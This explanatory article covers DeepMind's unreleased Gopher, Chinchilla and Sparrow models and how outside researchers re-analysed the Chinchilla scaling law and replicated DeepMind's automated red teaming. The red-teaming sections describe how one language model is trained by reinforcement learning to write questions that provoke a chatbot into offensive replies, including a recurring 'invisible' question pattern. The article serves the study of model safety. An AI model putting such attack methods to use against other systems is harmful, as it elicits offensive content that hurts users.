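# DeepMind's unreleased language models and outside replication of its safety findings

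## The models DeepMind withheld and the safety research done on them

Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow are language models that DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, built between 2020 and 2022. DeepMind described all three in long technical papers and used them for safety research on how often such models produce offensive or false text, how to find these faults before users do, and how to remove them through training. It did not release the models, so researchers elsewhere could read the findings but could not rerun the experiments on the same models.

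### Gopher

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given the tokens so far". To generate text, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the passage and starts again.

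The model computes the probabilities from a very large set of learned numbers called weights, or parameters. Pretraining is the long first stage of learning that sets these weights. The training program feeds the model real text, compares its prediction with the token that comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights that was trained this way on 300 billion tokens. Gopher's model card, a standard form on which developers record what a model is and what it is for, dates the model to December 2020, a year before the paper came out.

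The training text came from MassiveText, which DeepMind assembled during 2020 from web pages, books, news articles, Wikipedia and computer code. It holds 2.35 billion documents, about 10.5 terabytes, and Gopher was trained on roughly an eighth of it. Rae and colleagues also trained five smaller models, the smallest with 44 million weights, on the same text and for the same number of tokens. Any difference in behaviour between the six is therefore due to size (and the extra computing that larger models require), which made the family useful for studying whether bigger models are more or less safe.

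Gopher was a strong model for its day. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 60.0% correctly. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI described in 2020, scored 43.9%.

A freshly pretrained model continues text rather than holding a conversation. When the researchers asked Gopher "What am I thinking?", one of its continuations was a diary entry about lying awake on a Friday night. They tried two ways of getting more useful replies. Prompting means placing text before the user's words so that the most likely continuation is the kind you want. DeepMind's prompt described a respectful and polite assistant and gave a sample conversation, which led Gopher to answer questions more or less as an assistant would. The researchers called this setup Dialogue-Prompted Gopher. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on a smaller, more selective body of text, which changes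 the model's weights. The team fine-tuned a copy of Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue and asked people to compare its replies with those of the prompted version. Across 1,400 ratings, people preferred the fine-tuned version 50% of the time, which surprised the researchers.

Rae and colleagues published the text of their prompt, so anyone can try it on another model. But fine-tuning a model requires either its weights or the help of whoever holds them.

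### Chinchilla

Chinchilla came out of research on how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, so with fixed computation, a larger model must be trained on less text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion weights, to find the best balance. They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, and that Gopher was therefore much too big for the amount of text it was trained on.

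To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rough formula, that took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, close to Gopher's 5.0 × 10²³. Chinchilla is smaller than Gopher but did better on nearly every task, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU. Its model card is dated March 2022.

Chinchilla's smaller size made it easier to run than Gopher. At two bytes per weight, Gopher's weights alone take up about 560 gigabytes of memory, and Chinchilla's about 140. Even if DeepMind had released Gopher freely, a university group without a rack of specialised chips could have done little with it. More people could have run Chinchilla, though still not many.

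### Sparrow

Sparrow is a dialogue agent, meaning a model that answers questions over several turns of conversation. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, made it from Chinchilla by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning a program tries things and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent. No formula exists for a good conversation, so here the reward comes, at one remove, from people. The procedure ran in a loop:

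1. The team gave Chinchilla a prompt that made it behave as an assistant, much as they had done with Gopher, and let paid raters talk to it.
2. In one task the raters saw several possible replies and picked the best. In another they saw a single rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and tried to steer the model into breaking it. There were 23 rules.
3. From these judgements the team trained reward models, which are models that score another model's outputs as a human judge would. One kind predicts which reply a rater will prefer: if the candidate replies get scores r₁ to rₖ, the predicted chance that the rater picks reply b is exp(r_b) divided by the sum of all the exp(rᵢ). Another estimates the probability that a conversation broke a given rule.
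4. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the dialogue model towards replies with high scores. The reward added the preference score to the average score across the rules, and subtracted a little for length and a lot for bad formatting. A further penalty applied when the model drifted too far from its starting point, because otherwise it tends to collapse onto one reply that happens to score well.
5. Raters talked to the improved model, and their new judgements went back into step 3.

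The best version also used the reward models while answering. It drafted eight replies, four of them after a Google search, and showed the user only the highest-scoring one.

Sparrow's dialogue model and reward models all started from Chinchilla. The team also prompted Chinchilla to write some of the hostile questions used in training. Reinforcement learning left the first 64 of the network's 80 layers exactly as pretraining had set them, so DeepMind could hardly have released Sparrow's weights without releasing most of Chinchilla's.

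*Building safer dialogue agents*, DeepMind's public announcement of 22 September 2022, called Sparrow "a research model and proof of concept".

### What DeepMind kept and what it printed

The model cards for the two underlying models have the same entry under intended users: "DeepMind researchers. We will not make this model available publicly." DeepMind also warns in the cards against building applications on either model without further work on safety and fairness, which only partly explains why it withheld them.

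DeepMind also withheld the training text. The Gopher paper includes a datasheet for MassiveText, a questionnaire similar to a model card but for data. In it, DeepMind answers "No" to whether it will distribute the collection to third parties and "No" to whether the software that cleaned and filtered the text is available. Rae and colleagues described the filtering in an appendix and remarked that collecting a fresh version of the same kind of data would be relatively cheap, so an outside group with the money could assemble a similar corpus. But without the original, nobody outside DeepMind could check whether a particular offensive sentence that Gopher produced had been in its training text.

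A third limit is that DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla only once each, because of the expense. Training starts from random numbers, so a second run might have produced a model that behaved somewhat differently, but nobody measured how much. The Gopher card offers the breadth of the tests as a partial substitute for repeated runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues added that Chinchilla can be compared with Gopher, which was trained on the same collection of text. Both points are fair, but any measured rate of offensive replies from Gopher still describes a single set of weights, which only DeepMind has ever held.

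DeepMind did publish a great deal about its models, more than many companies publish now. For Gopher, it gave the architecture (80 layers, each with 128 attention heads, the components that relate one token to another), the learning rate, the batch size, the share of training text from each source, and results on 152 tasks. In an appendix on mistakes, DeepMind reported that the numerical format used to save memory had left many of Gopher's weights stuck for long stretches of training, which hurt its performance, and explained how other groups could avoid this. The Chinchilla paper lists the configurations of its test models, including the number of layers.

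For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues published all the rules with the literature behind them, the wording of the question they put to the rule model, the reward formulas, and the prompts, including a "less safe" prompt written to make the model easier to trick. They also included sample dialogues in which Sparrow does badly, such as one in which it invents Google searches and attributes them to a user's husband. They put 200 full conversations online, with their own ratings of whether the answers were correct. For the much larger set of data that trained the reward models, the paper gives only counts: about 73,000 comparisons between replies, about a third of them from an earlier DeepMind project, and 14,576 conversations in which raters tried to make the model break a rule.

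With this much detail, a laboratory with enough chips could train a model much like Gopher, though it could not put new questions to Gopher itself. Some parts of the work, such as a rule list or a prompt, need no chips at all.

### Safety as a reason for building the models

Safety was among the purposes of these models from the start. Rae and colleagues wrote that language models are a powerful tool for developing safe AI, and that this was "a central motivation of our work". They argued that people need to be able to tell machines what they want, including in subtle cases, and that machines need to be able to explain what they are doing, both of which require language. They had particular schemes in mind, such as debate, in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's statements so that a human judge can decide between them. Geoffrey Irving, last author on both the Gopher and Sparrow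 papers, had helped propose debate in 2018. Such a scheme cannot be tried on a model too weak to follow an argument, which explains the interest in building strong ones.

Gopher's model card lists safety and fairness research among the model's primary uses, but restricts the model to DeepMind's own staff. The two are consistent if DeepMind's staff were to do the research, but the restriction is harder to reconcile with an argument elsewhere in the paper. Rae and colleagues argued that many harms are best dealt with after pretraining, by means such as fine-tuning and monitoring, because a laboratory can correct mistakes at that stage much faster than it can train a new model. They added that any particular claim of this sort has to be tested empirically. Fine-tuning requires a model's weights, so only DeepMind could run the experiments on Gopher that they thought most promising. The paper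 ends by calling for "broad development of analysis and interpretability tools", which often require the weights too.

DeepMind's researchers did run a good many such experiments. The ones that matter most here are these:

- In the Gopher paper itself, Rae and colleagues measured how the production and the detection of toxic language change with model size across the six models.
- Ethan Perez and colleagues, in 2022, had Gopher write questions that would provoke Dialogue-Prompted Gopher into bad behaviour. This is a form of red teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the faults.
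- Jacob Menick and colleagues, also in 2022, trained GopherCite, a version of Gopher that backs its answers to single questions with quoted evidence.
- Glaese and colleagues extended that method to whole conversations in Sparrow and added the rules.
- Tom Lieberum and colleagues, in 2023, looked inside Chinchilla for circuits, the internal components that together carry out one particular task, in this case answering multiple-choice questions.

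These studies depend on the withheld weights to different degrees. Perez and colleagues used Gopher, but their method of having one model attack another works with any two models that can write. Lieberum and colleagues had to read the activity inside the network, which published tables cannot replace. The effect of closed models on safety research is therefore better judged study by study, by asking what researchers outside DeepMind could not check or build on and how much time or knowledge they lost as a result.

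One common way to judge research is by its counterfactual credit, which is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. A result that other people can use has an obvious way of making a difference. Does a result deserve less credit if it stayed inside the laboratory because nobody else had the model?

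## Four ways of checking a published result, and what each requires

Suppose DeepMind reports how often Gopher continues a rude prompt with rude text. An outsider who doubts the figure can check it in four ways, only one of which strictly requires access to Gopher.

- Re-analysis means working again on the original study's own data or figures. The outsider takes DeepMind's published scores and redoes the arithmetic.
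- Reproduction means running the same experiment on the same model to see whether the same numbers come out. For Gopher, only DeepMind could do this.
- Replication means running the same experiment on a different model, or with new data, to see whether the finding holds there too.
- Extension means new work that starts from the original result or its materials, for instance by trying Sparrow's rule list on another chatbot. It tests the original only indirectly. If the original was wrong, the new work may fail in some visible way, or it may simply carry the error along.

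Some fields swap the meanings of reproduction and replication, and machine learning researchers often use either word for any sort of check. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on how model performance grows with size, discusses one check of DeepMind's work under the heading "Replication Efforts" and then describes it as an attempt to "reproduce" the original method. By the definitions above, the check was a re-analysis.

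The most useful check depends on the claim. A model-specific finding is a claim about one model, such as how often Gopher gives offensive replies. Replication on another model cannot settle it, because Gopher's rate may be what DeepMind reported even if GPT-3's is twice as high. A method finding is a claim that a technique works, for instance that training on people's judgements makes a dialogue agent break fewer rules. Anyone with a suitable model can test that, as other groups did with DeepMind's automated red teaming. If the technique fails on another model, the reason is hard to identify. The technique may be weak, the model may be unsuitable, or the outside group may have missed a step that the paper leaves out.

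Most papers contain both sorts of claim, and some claims fall in between. For example, Rae and colleagues compared six sizes of Gopher, all trained on one body of text, but readers naturally take the result as evidence about large models in general. To test a trend like that, outsiders need a family of models of different sizes, though it doesn't have to be DeepMind's.

### What each level of access allows

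Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sorted how researchers use language models into five groups: sampling from the model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and using information or materials from its development, such as the training data. A researcher who has the weights can do the first four. Two lower levels of access are the paper alone and a set of sample outputs, and most outsiders never had more than these for Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow.

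| What outsiders have | What they can do | What they still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The paper only | Re-analyse printed tables and plots; replicate a well-described method on another model | Put a new question to the model |
| Sample outputs | Rate the same replies again and look for faults the authors missed | Find out how the model replies to anything else, or whether the samples are typical |
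| A query interface | Run thousands of new prompts; reproduce tests of behaviour; measure how probable the model makes a given text, if the owner shows the probabilities | Retrain the model or look inside it |
| Fine-tuning on the owner's service | Test whether a training technique works on this model | Trace what the training changed inside it |
| The weights | Run, retrain, inspect and alter the model | Check which texts it learned from |
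| The training data | Search for a particular sentence; with enough chips, train a similar model from scratch | Examine the original model, if its weights are still missing |

A query interface is one form of structured access, which means using a model on the owner's terms without holding the weights. It gives less certainty than it seems to, because the owner may change the model or not disclose how it was made. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's odd behaviour to human feedback in its training. The observations were sound, but the researcher learned after publication that the model had received no such training, so the explanation was wrong.

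The last two rows of the table are independent, since a company can publish weights without the data, or data without the weights. Bucknall and Trager also list two easily overlooked kinds of material: snapshots of a model at different stages of training, and model families such as the six Gophers. In the literature they examined, work on alignment and on evaluation made heavy use of model families.

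That literature consisted of 66 safety papers published from 2020 to April 2023. In 32 of them, the researchers or their organisation had built the model. Another 22 used open models, 6 used a query interface, and 6 used a mixture. Five of the 15 papers on evaluation relied on an interface alone, but none of the 19 on alignment or the 25 on interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) did. The sample leans towards insiders because Bucknall and Trager started with publications from five AI companies and research groups, including DeepMind, and then added papers that cited them. It still gives a fair idea of which research a query interface can support.

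In interviews with 12 researchers, seven who all work mainly at universities said that access often decides whether a project goes ahead at all. One wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, which was impossible without a practical way to fine-tune. The largest open models would have been too expensive and complicated to use instead.

Bucknall and Trager's list covers models and what goes into them, but not the raw results of the original experiments, such as the score of every trial run. The best-documented outside check of DeepMind's language-model research depended on those results.

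### The Chinchilla scaling law

The check concerned the rule for balancing model size against training text, a result about capability rather than safety. DeepMind had recorded the loss of each of its 400-odd test models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues drew their conclusion from these losses in three ways. In Approach 1, they trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of computation. In Approach 2, they fixed nine computation budgets and varied the model size within each. Loss is higher when a model is too small for its budget or too big to see enough text, so they fitted a parabola to the losses for each budget and read off the size at its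 lowest point.

Approach 3 was more ambitious. They fitted one formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and endless text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

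Anyone can use these numbers to work out that Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. With 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, Gopher has a size penalty of 0.05 and a text penalty of 0.25, bringing the total loss to 1.99. Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, has penalties of 0.08 and 0.16 and a total loss of 1.94.

The formula also gives the best size for any budget. Computation C is about 6 × N × D, so D = C/(6N), and putting this into the formula leaves only N to choose:

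L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6/C)^β·N^β

As N grows, the size penalty falls and the text penalty rises, because a bigger model leaves less computation for text. At the best size the two slopes cancel:

α·A·N^(−α−1) = β·B·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1)

Collecting the powers of N on one side gives

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB)·(C/6)^β

and therefore

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

So the best size grows as computation to the power β/(α+β). The same steps give an exponent of α/(α+β) for the amount of text, and the two exponents add up to 1. A large β means the text penalty shrinks quickly as the text grows, so more of any extra computation should go into size.

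The printed constants give an exponent for model size of 0.28/0.62 = 0.452. With ten times the computation, that means a model 2.8 times as big and 3.5 times as much text. If both grew equally, each exponent would be 0.5 and each factor about 3.2. An earlier OpenAI study (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) had put the size exponent at 0.73, which is why companies had been building such big models.

Approach 1 gave an exponent of 0.50, Approach 2 gave 0.49 and Approach 3 gave 0.46. Small differences in an exponent grow over many factors of ten. For a model of 67 billion weights, Approach 2 gave 1.7 trillion training tokens and Approach 3 gave 4.1 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that Approach 3 predicted smaller optimal models. They suggested that this happened because the best size seemed to grow more slowly at high budgets and their fitting procedure gave the expensive runs more weight.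 This explanation was plausible, but most of the gap had another cause.

### A re-analysis from the colours of a plot

DeepMind had published the formula, the constants, the starting points of the fitting procedure and a plot of the runs, but not the losses themselves. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) extracted the losses from the plot.

Besiroglu and colleagues worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The plot has one dot for each run. A dot's position gives the model's size and the computation spent on it, which together determine the number of tokens, and its colour gives the loss. Since the figure was stored as a drawing rather than a grid of pixels, the file contained the exact coordinates and colour of every dot. They converted it to a format that a program can search, read off 245 dots, and matched each colour against the scale printed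 beside the plot. The scale has only 256 shades, so they could recover each loss only to within about 0.01. They set aside five runs with very high losses, all from large models trained on less than 0.4 tokens per weight.

To the other 240 they fitted the same formula by the same procedure, and got

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The exponent for the best size is now 0.3658/(0.3478 + 0.3658) = 0.513, in line with Approaches 1 and 2. To see what this means in practice, take the budget that Hoffmann and colleagues calculated for Gopher, 5.76 × 10²³ operations, and put each set of constants into the formula for N:

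| Constants | α | β | Exponent for size | Best size | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, as printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.452 | 32 billion | 93 |
| DeepMind's, before rounding | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 0.456 | 40 billion | 59 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 0.513 | 72 billion | 18 |

If DeepMind had followed the refitted formula, it would have built almost the same model as the actual Chinchilla, which was trained on 20 tokens per weight. The published formula would have led to a model less than half that size.

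The middle row uses more precise constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues found in comments that DeepMind had left in its paper's source files. The formula raises numbers like 100 billion to the power β, so rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 makes the text penalty about 13% too high at 100 billion tokens. Rounding accounts for most of the visible mismatch between the printed formula and the dots, but it hardly changes the exponent, as the table shows.

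The fitting program shifted the exponent. Such a program starts from a guess at the constants, adjusts them step by step to reduce the total error, and stops when further steps bring too little improvement. DeepMind's team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. With several hundred runs, that made every improvement look several hundred times smaller, so the program stopped before reaching the best constants. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, confirmed this after Besiroglu and colleagues published their first version.

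The same mistake explains why the paper's uncertainty estimates were so small. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeating the fit on random samples of the runs to see how much the answer varies. For Approach 3, they reported that the size exponent lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or about fifty times wider. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval fifty times narrower would require 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. The program had stopped early on every sample, leaving the constants close to their starting values, so the estimates barely varied between samples.

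The reconstruction itself could be at fault. Besiroglu and colleagues had only 245 of the 400 or more runs. They tested whether a random subset could have produced such a large difference and found it extremely unlikely. But a statistical test cannot rule out a misread axis, so Borgeaud's confirmation is better evidence than any of their significance levels.

One blogger suspected that Besiroglu and colleagues had misread the model-size axis, which has no tick marks. Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a post on a blog about software engineering data, repeated the extraction from the original file and at first got sizes that differed from theirs by about 10%. Both extractions were attempts to recover numbers that DeepMind already had. Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated positions on the axis from the height of the printed labels, while the blogger had relied on a dashed line that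 seemed to mark 40 billion weights. After the two sides corresponded, the blogger checked the neighbouring plot and found that the line stands at about 39.6 billion, which accounts for the whole difference and shows that Besiroglu and colleagues had read the axis correctly. Even the blogger's mistaken sizes had given α and β of 0.35 and 0.37, the same as theirs to two decimal places.

### What the error affected

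The formula's error did not affect Chinchilla, because DeepMind had trained it with the ratio that Approaches 1 and 2 recommended. It affected people who used the formula for other purposes. Others adopted the formula because it predicts the loss for any model size and any amount of text, whereas Approaches 1 and 2 only give the best model for a training budget.

Besiroglu and colleagues listed some of the work that had used the constants when they announced their findings in April 2024. Sardana and Frankle had used them to work out how much longer to train a small model when many people will use it, since small models are cheaper to run. Others had used them to weigh carbon emissions against performance, to choose the size of a small open model called TeenyTinyLlama, and to argue in a popular blog post that the world was running out of training text. Epoch's own researchers had relied on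 them several times, including to estimate an upper limit on the computation needed to train models that could replace human researchers.

These were all extensions, and none of them exposed the error, because a formula gives an answer whether or not it is right. The clues had been in the paper since March 2022, in a table that listed the suspiciously narrow interval directly beneath two wider ones. The first published explanation came two years later, from people who had measured the colours of plotted dots.

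### Later tests of the law

Other groups have since checked the rest of the analysis. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used the standard formula to calculate the number of weights in each of the 50 models from the dimensions listed in DeepMind's paper. None of the results matched the numbers DeepMind reported, and the worst was off by 15.2%. They matched 44 of the 50 by assuming that each attention layer has five blocks of weights instead of the usual four. DeepMind's paper doesn't make clear which count is right. A few lines of DeepMind's code or the small test models themselves would have settled it.

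The choice of sizes made little difference when they refitted the law with each of the three sets, using Besiroglu and colleagues' code. The constants agreed within their margins of error, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per weight. They then distorted the sizes on purpose to see how the result would change. Multiplying every size by the same factor shifted the ratio but left it steady as budgets grew. Adding the same number to every size had a greater effect, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones and so makes the best ratio drift with the budget. They concluded that the main results withstand sizable errors.

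*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that Approach 2, which had seemed the safe one, gives slightly wrong answers even on perfect, noise-free data. The method fits a parabola, which is symmetrical, to a loss curve that is lopsided whenever α and β differ, so the parabola's lowest point misses the true minimum. With DeepMind's published constants, the recommended amount of text is off by only 0.3% to about 5%, depending on how wide a range of sizes the experimenters try. The error is larger when the trial runs lie mostly on one side of the minimum.

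Czech and colleagues used data from Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, to estimate what this could cost. On that data, Approach 2 led to a recommendation of about 60% more text than Approach 3 did. They calculated that following Approach 2 at the scale of the largest Llama 3 model would waste 6.5% of the computation, worth about $1.4 million, with a plausible range of $0.4 million to $2.9 million. They recommend Approach 3, done properly, and describe a way to do it in which the program searches over only α and β and calculates the other three constants directly.

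Another criticism is that the formula adds the two penalties together, which implies that more text helps a small model exactly as much as it helps a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta with 134 training runs of their own and 404 from another group. The formula did well in the middle of the range but was off by several percent at the edges, where a model is very large or very small for the amount of text. Raising the sum of the two penalties to a power k, which they also fitted to the data, cut the average error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) called the formula's fit relatively poor. It replaced the formula with a small neural network fitted to the reconstructed DeepMind data and got a size exponent of 0.482, against 0.513 with the formula. The two exponents are still close enough that a company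 would build much the same model with either.

The disagreements become serious when someone uses a scaling law to predict far beyond the runs it was fitted to, which is what companies want it for. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, October 2026) examined four sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. For each set, it looked for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well as those found by the standard procedure. At 300 times the computation of the largest run, equally good fits gave estimates of the computation needed for a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 in one dataset and 146 in another. Besiroglu and colleagues had already warned of this problem on a smaller scale. At 10²⁶ operations, their own fit was compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per weight.

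The clearest support for DeepMind's general rule comes from other teams that trained new models. Besiroglu and colleagues cite two such replications, by Google's PaLM 2 team and by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at roughly the same rate, and DeepSeek added that the best ratio depends on the quality of the text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* gives a good explanation of why OpenAI's earlier exponent was so different, attributing much of the gap to OpenAI's leaving some weights out of its count and using small models. The paper simulates the Chinchilla study under those conditions and gets an exponent close to OpenAI's.

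The rule that model size and training text should grow about equally has held up well, and so has the figure of about 20 tokens per parameter for compute budgets like Chinchilla's. The formula's published constants were wrong. The formula describes DeepMind's runs reasonably well but is unreliable for budgets hundreds of times larger.

### What outsiders needed

None of these checks used the weights of Gopher or Chinchilla, and it's hard to see how the weights would have helped. Someone with a full copy of Chinchilla could have measured its loss, which is one data point, but would have learned nothing about a fitting program that stopped too early. The re-analysis needed a table of about 400 rows, each listing size, tokens and loss. The fitting code would have been even more useful, since it contained the averaging mistake.

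Releasing the weights doesn't guarantee that outsiders get such a table either. Meta let anyone download Llama 3, but Czech and colleagues still had to extract the data from its trial runs from a published figure, using Besiroglu and colleagues' technique. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 19 came with analysis code and 17 with scores or model checkpoints, so DeepMind was in the majority in not releasing such material.

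The missing table explains only part of the two-year delay. The plot and the strange interval were available from the first day, so a determined reader could have done in 2022 what Besiroglu and colleagues did in 2024. But without the table, the check was laborious enough that nobody published one sooner. Once the 245 points were online, people kept finding new uses for them. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) combined them with the dimensions printed in DeepMind's paper to separate the effect of a network's width from that of its depth. Mlodozeniec and Frei did that work at Google DeepMind, using the Chinchilla data that outsiders had reconstructed from the plot.

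## Red teaming: a method repeated on other models

To check the scaling law's constants, outsiders had to recover DeepMind's results from a plot. DeepMind's work on automated red teaming was easier to check because anyone with a few language models could rerun the method.

Companies often pay people to do red teaming, but the work is slow and people overlook things. In 2016 Microsoft took down a chatbot called Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) cited that failure and had a language model write the provocative messages instead of relying on people.

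### How the method works

The method has three parts:

1. A generator, which is a language model, writes a question.
2. The target, which is the chatbot under test, replies.
3. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, reads the question and the reply and estimates the probability that the reply is offensive. A reply counts as a failure if the estimate is 0.5 or higher.

In DeepMind's experiments, the question writer, the target and the classifier were all Gopher models. The full-size Gopher wrote the questions, and Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, the same model with its assistant prompt, answered them. The classifier was a 1.4-billion-parameter Gopher fine-tuned on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a public collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots. The method doesn't require access to the target's weights, since the other two models need only the text of its replies.

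Perez and colleagues tried four ways of producing questions:

- In zero-shot generation, Gopher continued a short heading for a list of questions to ask someone. The prompt contained no examples and no request to be provocative.
- In few-shot generation, the prompt also included five questions from the zero-shot batch, mostly ones that had already worked. A question's chance of selection was proportional to exp(r/0.1), where r is the classifier's score for the reply. A question that had scored 0.9 was therefore e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely to appear as one that had scored 0.1.
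- In supervised learning, the team fine-tuned the generator on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies.
- In reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned generator kept writing questions and received a reward of −log(1 − r) for each. The reward is 0.7 when the classifier is undecided (r = 0.5) and 4.6 when it is 99% sure that the reply is offensive. As with Sparrow, the team added a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

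### What DeepMind found

Of the generator's 500,000 zero-shot questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. Few-shot generation raised the rate to 7.7% and supervised learning to 8.7%. The rate with reinforcement learning was 13.9% under the strongest drift penalty and 42.3% under the weakest. Questions that paid people had written for Bot-Adversarial Dialogue drew offensive replies 11.7% of the time.

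The highest rate, 42.3%, came with the weakest penalty, when 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", mostly in variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. That rate therefore mostly measures how well one kind of question works. Neither it nor the zero-shot figure estimates how often Gopher would offend ordinary users, but the zero-shot questions were much more varied.

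The generated questions also exposed faults that people had missed. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases in Gopher's replies that most often went with an offensive rating, and 37 of them never appeared in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. People tended to provoke the chatbot by being rude. About 36% of their questions were rated offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions. The team concluded that human and automated red teaming complement each other, which seems right.

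All of these rates depend on the classifier, whose errors matter a lot when offensive replies are rare. As a made-up example, suppose that only 1% of the replies were really offensive, and that the classifier caught 90% of those but also flagged 3% of the harmless ones. It would report 0.9 × 1% + 0.03 × 99%, or about 3.9%, and three quarters of the flagged replies would be harmless. The paper puts the classifier's accuracy at 84.5%, but that figure is for the provoked conversations, where offensive text is far more common, so the error rate on Gopher's replies could be quite different.

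Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed classifier can raise false alarms and recommended that people or other classifiers check what it flags. Outside readers could do this only for the few dozen replies printed in the paper. Later that year, Anthropic, another AI company, released a dataset of 38,961 attacks for others to analyse with its own study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022).

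### The New York University replication

The closest replication was *No Offense Taken* (October 2023), in which Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku ran all four versions of the method at New York University with small public models. They explained that Gopher models were "quite large and cumbersome to query and fine-tune" and less widely used or publicly available. Releasing the weights might not have changed much, because the model's size was also an obstacle. To fine-tune the generator, DeepMind had split Gopher across 128 cores of Google's specialised AI chips.

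The generator was GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with about 770 million weights, less than 1/300 the size of Gopher. The target was BlenderBot, a public dialogue model. The classifier was a public model trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset and on toxic comments from Wikipedia.

DeepMind had fine-tuned its generator on successful zero-shot questions. Srivastava and colleagues did the same, but also trained a second generator on successful few-shot questions and then applied reinforcement learning to both generators.

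| How the generator produced questions | Offensive replies, Perez and colleagues | Offensive replies, Srivastava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 1.67% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 14.7% |
| Supervised, on zero-shot questions | 8.7% | 3.71% |
| Reinforcement learning after that | 13.9% to 42.3% | 4.15% |
| Supervised, on few-shot questions | not tried | 42.05% |
| Reinforcement learning after that | not tried | 68.91% |

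Srivastava and colleagues concluded that the small models didn't achieve the same results but followed similar trends. This is broadly right. In both studies, plain prompting exposed some failures, further training exposed more, and reinforcement learning made the questions repetitive. In the New York study, 83% of the questions from the trained generator contained the same sexual word.

The results match less closely in the details. The 68.91% came from the variation, so it doesn't replicate anything DeepMind did. The version closest to DeepMind's reinforcement learning reached only 4.15%, hardly more than the supervised version it started from. Few-shot generation did slightly worse than supervised learning at DeepMind, but about four times as well in New York. Srivastava and colleagues found much the same pattern with two other targets, so BlenderBot is probably not the cause. The small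 generator may have had too few zero-shot successes to learn from. Their use of a different reinforcement learning algorithm could also have contributed.

The New York group thanked Ethan Perez for his guidance and for "helping us resolve any problems that came up in the process". The original paper lists Perez's affiliations as DeepMind and New York University. His help makes it less likely that the differences arose because the group misunderstood a step. It also means the replication doesn't show whether a group with only the paper could have done the same.

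### Why the percentages cannot be compared

The table's rates of 1.67% for BlenderBot and 3.7% for Gopher don't show that BlenderBot is safer. The studies used different generators, targets and classifiers, and each of these affects the rate.

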